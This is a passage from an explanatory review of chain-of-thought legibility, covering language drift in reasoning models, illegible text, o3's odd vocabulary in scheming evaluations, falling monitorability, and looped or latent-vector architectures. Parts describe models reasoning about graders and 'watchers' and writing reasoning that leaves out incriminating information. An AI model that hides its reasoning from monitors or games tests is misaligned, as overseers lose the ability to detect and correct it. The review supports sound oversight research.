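where P(s) is the probability that a person would write s. Suppose people answer a question with 66 in 90% of cases and 63 in the rest. A model that answers 66 with a probability of 99.9% has a drift of 0.37, and one that does so with a probability of 99.9999% has a drift of 1.06. The drift grows without limit as the model approaches certainty, even if its reasoning text never changes. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the text needn't change, but they count a new relation between the text and the answer as drift too.

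Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, either with reinforcement learning or with supervised learning on written solutions. Three other small models then read part of each reasoning text, without the question, and predicted the answer it would lead to. In the table, the first three columns of figures give the percentage of problems solved. The last column is negative where the text from reinforcement learning was harder for these other models to follow than the text from supervised learning.

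| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Written solutions | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 79 | 63 | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller infer that reasoning text drifts from ordinary language when a model has to discover new behaviour, but not when it can rely on behaviour it already has.

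But Llama and Gemma still got most problems wrong, and confused reasoning is hard to follow even if every word has its ordinary meaning. In one example, the trained Llama mixes up the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. That could be a change in what its words mean, or an ordinary mistake by a weak model. The difference in readability remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, which reduces this concern. But they used only one dataset, and the supervised models had learned to imitate tidy human solutions.

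### English and Chinese in R1-Zero

R1-Zero was the first well-documented case of a large model's reasoning text departing from ordinary language during reinforcement learning. It mixed English and Chinese, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the same training. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned mostly from English and Chinese text.

For R1, DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language was

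number of words in the target language / total number of words

so a text with 90 English words out of 100 earns an additional 0.9. To measure what this costs, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. Without it, the model gradually mixed languages more. With it, the mixing stayed stable, scores in mathematics were about the same, and scores in coding were slightly lower. A small loss doesn't show that a mixture is the better medium, since any additional goal competes with the reward for correct answers.

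Mixing languages is also a mild form of drift, since bilingual people do it too and a Chinese word in an English sentence can keep its ordinary meaning. The reward is limited too. It only counts words by language, so nonsense written entirely in English would get the highest score.

DeepSeek used other methods to make R1 readable. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 was first trained on examples that included reasoning by R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected. When DeepSeek later collected about 600,000 more reasoning examples, it removed texts with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. R1's style therefore depends on which examples DeepSeek selected as well as on how much reinforcement learning changed it.

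### A study of gibberish and its correction

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and had GPT-4o score how hard each reasoning text was to follow. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, then returned to clear language for its answer. One text about a benzene compound included "sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6". DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with the reasoning model R1, almost never wrote this way, so Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

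However, Jose accessed R1 through Targon, a hosting company that ran the published model on its own computers. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code but a different host, Novita, and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Higher scores mean less legible text.

| Host | Average score | Texts scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
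|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. With Novita, no text scored above 5, and R1 also answered more accurately. The improvement was largest where Targon's version had written gibberish. On questions with an average score of 7 or more, Targon's version was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Most of the gibberish therefore seems to have come from a fault in how Targon ran the model. Jose accepted this and agreed that some of the paper's claims lack good evidence.

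He was more confident in the results for QwQ-32B, though he couldn't rule out that the host had affected them too. When he cut QwQ's text at the point where it became illegible and made the model answer, wrong answers rose by 36%. This suggests that the model needed something in the rest of the text, but the cut also removed any clear reasoning that came later. Across 100 attempts per question, legibility had almost no correlation with correctness (r = 0.061). If illegible text were a more powerful way to reason, QwQ should have done better when its text was less legible.

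Jose considers three explanations for illegible text: noise from unstable training, a compressed code, or what he calls vestigial reasoning. Vestigial reasoning consists of words that remain because they once accompanied successful steps, and that may still trigger useful computation without stating any of it. He thinks a code is unlikely, and the correlation supports that view.

Legibility can also mean how fully a model shows its work. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave two small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and had them try to finish the problem. The study covered 84,396 texts by 12 open models, and the test used only problems that all 12 had solved. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came 11th in how much its text helped the small models, while Kimi-K2-Thinking came first and DeepSeek-R1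 third. Across models, accuracy had a weak negative correlation with helpfulness (−0.39).

This test is weak evidence about whether reasoning text uses strange language, because a short text in perfect English can skip steps that a weaker reader needs. But it is evidence against the idea that stronger training always makes reasoning harder to follow, since R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking were among the four most accurate models.

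### Odd words in o3

Among the examples with no suspected hosting fault, the strangest text comes from OpenAI's o3. In tests that OpenAI ran with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledges that results from such tests depend on being able to read and trust the reasoning.

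In the o3 study, the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The odd words were also more common on GPQA questions than in the tests for deception, so they weren't limited to situations that might prompt a model to deceive. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn had suspected that a few striking excerpts were rare accidents, but conceded the point when another participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on reasoning text, cited figures from the study.

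Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research says in the same discussion that most of the repeated words, such as "disclaim disclaim", appeared only after safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model directly on reasoning text. Earlier versions of o3 didn't get stuck on these words, although some of their terms had already drifted in meaning. These changes in meaning are therefore better evidence of what happens when developers leave reasoning text alone, which the most bizarre passages don't show. They also resemble the gradual drift that the exploration argument in the previous section can't rule out.

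Schoen and nostalgebraist agree that the repetitions in reasoning text probably serve no purpose. In one transcript, a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on, which would be a very inefficient way to compute. Other odd wording does seem to have a use. "Watchers" apparently refers to the people or systems checking the model, which is close to its ordinary sense. A comment on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that the role of odd wording may vary with the training, so that some models don't use their gibberish, others could replace it with plain words, and others depend on it.

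Even text made of recognisable words can be hard to interpret. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied how OpenAI models reason about tests and graders. The reasoning text was often so non-linear and so dependent on the model's own vocabulary that it fitted several incompatible explanations for the model's actions.

Later OpenAI models provide mixed evidence. Published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the same odd words. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These words often made sense in context, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop. 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained its later models partly on o3's reasoning. If so, they learned o3's vocabulary from that text and aren't independent evidence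 of drift.

### Shorthand that saves no tokens

A penalty for length should favour any code that fits more meaning into fewer tokens. DeepSeek V3.2 was trained with such a penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. 1a3orn examined its reasoning on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As a reasoning text went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and began to abbreviate the names.

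The abbreviations mostly didn't save tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, but "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage took 92 tokens in the shorthand and 89 with the words written out. Leaving out letters saves a person effort, but a model writes in tokens, so the shorthand looks like a copy of human note-taking rather than a code that training had optimised.

The occasional Chinese words support the same conclusion. One Chinese phrase in reasoning text contained a wrong character that is pronounced "dào", like the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by its sound. A model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the error from human text.

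This is good evidence that pretraining still shapes reasoning text under pressure to change, and it fits the finding that models do well with short notes in a familiar style. But the examples come from one writer's reading of several hundred texts, and V3.2's training explicitly discouraged mixed languages. Human shorthand can also become hard for others to read.

### What OpenAI reported about Astra

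In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model's "monitorability" had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines the decrease as reasoning that contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. A model can leave out that information and still write flawless English, so the decrease doesn't mean that the text had become unreadable.

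OpenAI also reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, and that OpenAI has found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. Neither finding suggests a drift away from natural language. If anything, greater control would make it easier for the model to keep its text looking normal. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the change. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's reported use of looped transformers, though mainly because other companies might take the technique further.

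OpenAI says that keeping reasoning monitorable is a core goal of its research, so the reward for correct answers is no longer the only influence on its models' reasoning text.

### Is the bias from pretraining weak or strong?

This evidence could mean that the bias is weak. R1-Zero's text became hard to read, and o3 used familiar words with unfamiliar meanings. Schoen argues that reinforcement learning on answers changes word meanings by default, and that when a model's reasoning stays in clear English, we should suspect that its developers trained it to stay that way.

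According to the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, Anthropic directly trained the reasoning text of earlier Claude models and used text from those models to train later ones. The legibility of Claude's reasoning text is therefore weak evidence of what would happen without such training.

The other reading is that the bias is strong, since so much ordinary language survives. nostalgebraist points out that models from many companies, some more capable than o3, write reasoning text much closer to normal English. He also objects that Schoen's view can't be tested if unknown training can explain every readable model. The objection is fair, especially since the training OpenAI is known to have applied to o3's reasoning made the text less readable.

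R1-Zero is the best case for comparing the two readings, because DeepSeek gave it no written reasoning to imitate before reinforcement learning. Over 10,400 training steps, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its text. These are ordinary words for common steps in solving a problem, so reinforcement learning strengthened some human habits while weakening others.

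The bias from pretraining therefore seems strong enough to determine where reasoning text starts and to keep most of it recognisable, but too weak to keep every word's usual meaning. The evidence that it is weak comes mainly from two independent cases, R1-Zero and o3, and only o3 clearly involves changed meanings. Changed meanings matter more for the hypothesis of Levy and colleagues, and a legibility score can't detect them in a sentence that reads well.

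## Would models built from the start to compute in vectors do without words?

Most of the vector models described so far began as ordinary language models, including Coconut, from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Comparing them with models that reason in words may therefore measure the effect of that earlier training rather than what vectors can do. Shibo Hao, whose team built Coconut, raises this objection in the Quanta Magazine article *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*. He suspects that Coconut would have scored higher than 34% on grade-school mathematics if it had reasoned in vectors from the start of its training.

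Researchers have begun to test this by adding extra vector computation to pretraining. The resulting models are much better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but not clearly better than ordinary models that use the same amount of computation. They still write out their reasoning on hard problems, and they all learn from human text.

### Using the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a network with eight layers, four of which it can use repeatedly. The first two layers turn the text into vectors, e. The next four form a block, R, that runs in a loop:

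s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

The starting vectors s(0) are random, and the block receives e again on every loop. The last two layers turn the final vectors into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. The number of loops varied randomly during training and averaged about 32, so users can choose how many to run. For comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained the same network with a single pass through the block, on 180 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. ARC-Challenge and SciQ are sets of science questions, HellaSwag tests the choice of the most plausible continuation of a text, and the GSM8K scores are for answers with written steps.

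| Model | Training tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with one pass | 180 billion | 27.0 | 37.3 | 73.2 | 1.8 |
| Looped, 32 loops | 180 billion | 29.2 | 48.8 | 80.6 | 9.0 |
| Looped, 32 loops | 800 billion | 38.2 | 65.2 | 93.5 | 34.8 |
| Looped, cut to 1 loop | 800 billion | 24.1 | 29.3 | 47.1 | 0.0 |

With equal parameters and data, the looped model did better on every test. Geiping and colleagues write that its advantage was especially large on harder tasks such as ARC-Challenge and smaller on SciQ, which mostly requires recalling facts. The GSM8K scores fit that description, but the gain on ARC-Challenge was only 2.2 points, compared with 7.4 on SciQ.

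The looped model also used far more computation than the one trained with a single pass, since each token went through 132 layers instead of 8. Geiping and colleagues estimate that its pretraining took about as much computation as that of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the closest match among the models they list is OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens (7 × 4 is 28, and 32 × 0.8 trillion tokens for the looped model is about 26). OLMo-2 scored 61.9% on GSM8K with written steps and 57.4% on ARC-Challenge, well above the looped model's scores. Its training data was also more carefully chosen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping, but it provides no evidence that looping is the better use of computation.

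### Ten times as much text

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea at a much larger scale with Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers up to four times. After each loop, a small added component estimates whether to stop, so easy tokens can take fewer loops.

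The table compares the pretrained Ouro models with pretrained Qwen3 models, which have ordinary architectures. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version.

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Ouro-1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.3 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K | 70.3 | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
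| MATH-500 | 25.8 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

Ouro scores much higher than Qwen3 models of similar size and about as high as models two to three times larger. But looping saves memory, not computation. Four loops through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion, so Ouro-1.4B does more computation per token than Qwen3-4B. The training data also differed. Qwen3 was trained on almost five times as much text, while Ouro's last stage of pretraining included many questions with worked solutions, which may explain much of its very large lead on MATH-500.

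In a smaller experiment with a cleaner comparison, Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained looped networks of several sizes on 20 billion tokens, along with ordinary networks of the same total depth in which every layer had its own weights. The ordinary networks therefore did the same amount of computation with more parameters. They scored higher on average across six tests of language and general knowledge, by 2.5 to 3.9 points when the looped networks ran their layers four times.

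Looped networks did better on Mano, a task that repeats the same kind of operation. The network is given a nested arithmetic expression and must answer immediately with the remainder after dividing by 23. For example, "+ × 5 6 7" means 5 × 6 + 7 = 37, so the answer is 14. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems with 10, 16 and 24 operations, with a separate network trained for each length.

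| Network | 10 operations | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, one pass | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 12 layers, one pass | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 layers, two loops | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 layers, four loops | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |

The last three networks do the same amount of computation. At 24 operations, the one with three layers and four loops did far better than the one with 12 separate layers. A looped network learns an operation once and can use it at any depth, while an ordinary network must learn it separately in each layer that needs it. Looping therefore gives a network an inductive bias toward repeated procedures. However, these are the best results from three runs each, and the 12-layer network's sudden drop could mean that it needed more training, not that it couldn't represent a solution.

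Looping didn't help the networks memorise more facts, as looped and ordinary networks both stored about two bits of fact per parameter. Going from one loop to four raised Ouro-1.4B's MMLU score from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics, but only from 36% to 39% in global facts.

More loops also don't always produce more useful reasoning. When Geiping and colleagues' model could stop on its own, it ran about 3.5 more loops on MMLU's moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. On those scenarios, Ouro scored 24% with one loop and 26% with four, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

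### Do the loops replace writing?

In theory, a few loops can replace many written steps. Zhu, Wang and colleagues prove that a looped network can decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph in about 1 + log₂(D) loops, where D is the greatest distance between connected nodes. On each loop, the network joins paths it has already found, doubling the length it can cover. A path of 64 links takes seven loops, compared with about 64 vectors in the method from *Reasoning by Superposition*. But the proof requires vectors with twice as many dimensions as the graph has nodes, and it assumes that every position can attend to every other, while language models attend only to earlier positions.

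In real looped models, the loops end each time the model chooses a token. That token then enters at the bottom of the network, as in an ordinary model. The model of Geiping and colleagues even starts its loops from fresh random vectors for each token. When Geiping and colleagues started the loops from the previous token's final vectors instead, the model needed one or two fewer loops per token, without further training. A looped model can therefore pass vectors along a text, but they present this as a way to save time, not as a replacement for written steps.

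*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a LessWrong post, discusses whether AI companies will give up written reasoning for "neuralese", meaning reasoning in long, opaque chains of vectors. It measures how far a model has moved from text by counting the heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, that the model performs in sequence without producing something people can read. The post counts five per layer, or 470 for a pass through Qwen3-235B, and treats more than 10,000 as a real departure from current practice. At five per layer, the model of Geiping and colleagues performs 660 with 32 loops, and Ouro-2.6B performs 960. The Geiping model would need about 500 loops per token to reach 10,000.

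Writing out steps seems to help even a model with loops. On GSM8K, Geiping and colleagues' looped model scored 28.1% when the prompt gave no examples and 32.6% when it gave eight examples with written steps. With an added system prompt, the scores were 24.9% and 34.8%. This evidence is not conclusive, because the examples may have helped in other ways, such as by showing the expected answer format.

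Ouro's developers expected written reasoning to help. They tested the pretrained models on GSM8K and MATH-500 with written steps, then trained "Thinking" versions on 8.3 million examples, mostly in mathematics and code. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking scored 65.0% on AIME 2024, but because it used both loops and written reasoning, that score doesn't show how much either contributed.

Running more loops cannot yet replace writing a longer text. On AIME 2024, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scored 70.3% with three loops, 64.7% with the four it was trained on, and 39.0% with eight. Written reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, and looped models so far have no equivalent way to continue for as long as a problem requires.

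Zhu, Wang and colleagues claim that the loops also form a more faithful record than written reasoning, because the model's answer can change from one loop to the next. When the model judged whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs meant the same thing, its answers after two and four loops agreed only 361 times, so the later loops do affect the answer. But two random guesses at a yes-or-no question would agree about 500 times in 1,000, so the earlier answer was a poor guide to the later one, and neither answer shows how the model reached it.

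### Borrowing concepts from another model

Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, took a different approach. Their method, CoCoMix, teaches a model to produce vectors that stand for concepts. To find the concepts, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each of GPT-2's hidden vectors into a few active features out of a large set. One feature might respond to website addresses, for example. For every position in the training text, the researchers choose as concepts the features that most affect GPT-2's prediction of the next token.

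The new model learns to predict these features partway through its layers. It then compresses its predictions into one vector and inserts that vector after the token's own hidden vector. The remaining layers process both vectors.

Tack and colleagues trained models with 69 million to 1.38 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of web text. The largest matched an ordinary model of equal size with 21.5% fewer training tokens. This doesn't mean 21.5% less computation, because the inserted vectors double the number of positions in the later layers. In a shorter run on 20 billion tokens, average accuracy on five common-sense tests rose from 48.7% to 49.7%. With the smallest model, CoCoMix also did better than pause tokens using about the same amount of computation, so the content of the vectors seems to have helped, not just the extra positions.

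The method depends on breaking vectors into separate concepts. The model did worse when Tack and colleagues had it predict GPT-2's raw hidden vectors instead. The concepts are also partly readable. For example, strengthening the one for website addresses made the model write website addresses. However, these experiments don't test long reasoning. Each inserted vector also enters at the layer where the model computed it, so it can't carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom.

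Other groups are pursuing similar ideas. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) cites PonderLM-2, which Zeng, Li and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference as a way to pretrain models with "latent thoughts".

These models only partly address Hao's objection because, although they used extra vector computation from early in training, they were trained on human text. Ouro is trained to predict the next word from its vectors after each loop, and CoCoMix takes its concepts from a model trained on web pages. If such a model ends up with vectors that correspond closely to words, we can't tell whether that is because words suit the computation or because the model was trained to predict words.

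Small networks trained only on artificial problems avoid this difficulty. Xu and Sato compared looped models with models that wrote out their steps, and neither kind had learned any human language. Writing out enough steps worked at least as well as looping on most of the problems. But those steps weren't in English, so the result is evidence for writing out steps but not for using natural language to do it.

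### The cost of training on vectors

Developers also pretrain models to write tokens because hardware can process all the positions in a training text in parallel. Suppose a text contains 1,000 reasoning tokens and the network has 40 layers. The text already contains every input token, so the network doesn't have to finish position 499 before starting position 500. The hardware can compute the first layer at all 1,000 positions at once, then the second, and finish in 40 stages.

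If each step passes on a vector instead, the input at position 500 doesn't exist until the network has finished position 499. The 1,000 passes have to run one after another, which takes 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 stages. The amount of arithmetic is similar, but much of the hardware sits idle. Developers can use the idle hardware to process other texts, but each update to the weights still takes about 1,000 times as long.

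Long chains also make training unstable, because training requires calculating how a change at the first step would affect the last. If each step multiplies that effect by 1.01, it is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps, while at 0.99 per step only 0.004% of it remains. Even with only eight loops, Ouro's training loss jumped suddenly, so its developers reduced the number to four.

Looping over layers mostly avoids the first problem. When the text is already known, a 40-layer network that loops four times takes 160 stages however long the text is, because all positions go through each loop together. This is why Ouro could learn from trillions of tokens. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that looping, unlike pause tokens and Coconut, also doesn't lengthen the text the model has to read back.

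Researchers have found several ways to make training less demanding. Geiping and colleagues calculate the effect of changes through only the last eight loops, however many the model has run. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), each chunk of training text comes with a written thought. The training program converts that thought into a vector and gives it to the model in place of the one the model would have computed. Because all the inputs are available in advance, the model can train on the chunks in parallel, but someone has to supply the thoughts in words.

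*Thinking into the Future* (2026) limits the vectors to selected positions, where the model computes several before it writes the next token. Each vector is trained to predict a different upcoming token. The vectors can all attend to one another, so the model can compute them together.

Another possibility is to guess all the vectors and then correct them. Tirosh and colleagues cite work by Haoyi Wu, Zhihao Teng and Kewei Tu that does this with a general method called Jacobi iteration. Each round recomputes every vector at once from the previous round's guesses. After k rounds, the first k vectors are certain to be right, so a chain of 1,000 could take as many as 1,000 rounds. The method saves time only if the later vectors settle sooner. The MUX variant that revised its vectors in three rounds worked in a similar way, but its chain had only 24 vectors.

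### Will developers switch?

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists six arguments for expecting a switch to neuralese and seven against. Its author, who worked on it at the research group Aether, is not confident either way. When the post appeared, a prediction market gave a 47% chance that the first AI systems to transform society would reason mainly in text, and the author thought the chance was slightly higher.

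The main argument for switching to vectors is that text loses information. The post paraphrases the researcher Eric Drexler, who finds it implausible that the best internal language for a machine would consist of tokens standing for human speech sounds. Yu and colleagues similarly call vectors a "machine-native" medium. But the loss matters only to the extent that the model needs the information, and most of what it discards may be information it has finished using. The post also argues that a model with vector recurrence could do everything a model that reasons in text can, and more. That may well be true of what such models can represent, but Coconut shows that a trained model can fall far short of what its architecture allows.

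The growth of reinforcement learning is a stronger reason to expect change. Models already generate their attempts one token at a time during reinforcement learning, so a vector model loses less there than in pretraining. But a text model can still process all of a completed attempt in parallel to update its weights. The noisy soft tokens of Butt and colleagues can keep this advantage, since the program can record each noisy vector and treat it as a given input. But reinforcement learning brought no significant gains for Ouro, partly because fast text-generation software assumes that every token takes the same number of layers.

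The post's main argument against switching to vectors is that natural language is a strong local optimum, meaning that small changes away from it make a model worse even if some distant alternative would be better. The internet is full of reasoning in sentences, but there is no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors. A model also has to write essays, emails and code in forms that people use, so a model with very different internal concepts would have to translate them. This explains why models reason in words even if words are not the best medium. The argument would be much weaker if a developer found an inexpensive way to create good training data for vectors.

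Time is another constraint. Training runs rarely last more than about six months, according to the post. If loops double the time each update takes, a developer can fit in only half as many updates. Using more text per update can partly make up for this, but beyond a certain point the extra text adds little.

Readable reasoning also has commercial value. Customers can see why a model misunderstood an instruction, and developers can use the text to detect misuse or to train other models. A commenter on the post adds that a model could review its own written reasoning, insert a correction, and learn from the improved version, which would be harder with vectors. According to the post, companies would probably not keep readable reasoning for safety alone if vector models turned out to be much more capable. Another commenter expects that every company would then adopt them.

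Hao thinks leading companies are unlikely to change soon because they have invested so heavily in existing designs. Looping may be the exception, since it keeps ordinary text as the training data and allows all positions to be trained together. Fortune described reports that GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers. If those reports are right, a leading company has adopted more vector computation while keeping written reasoning, since OpenAI still measures how much Astra's reasoning text reveals.
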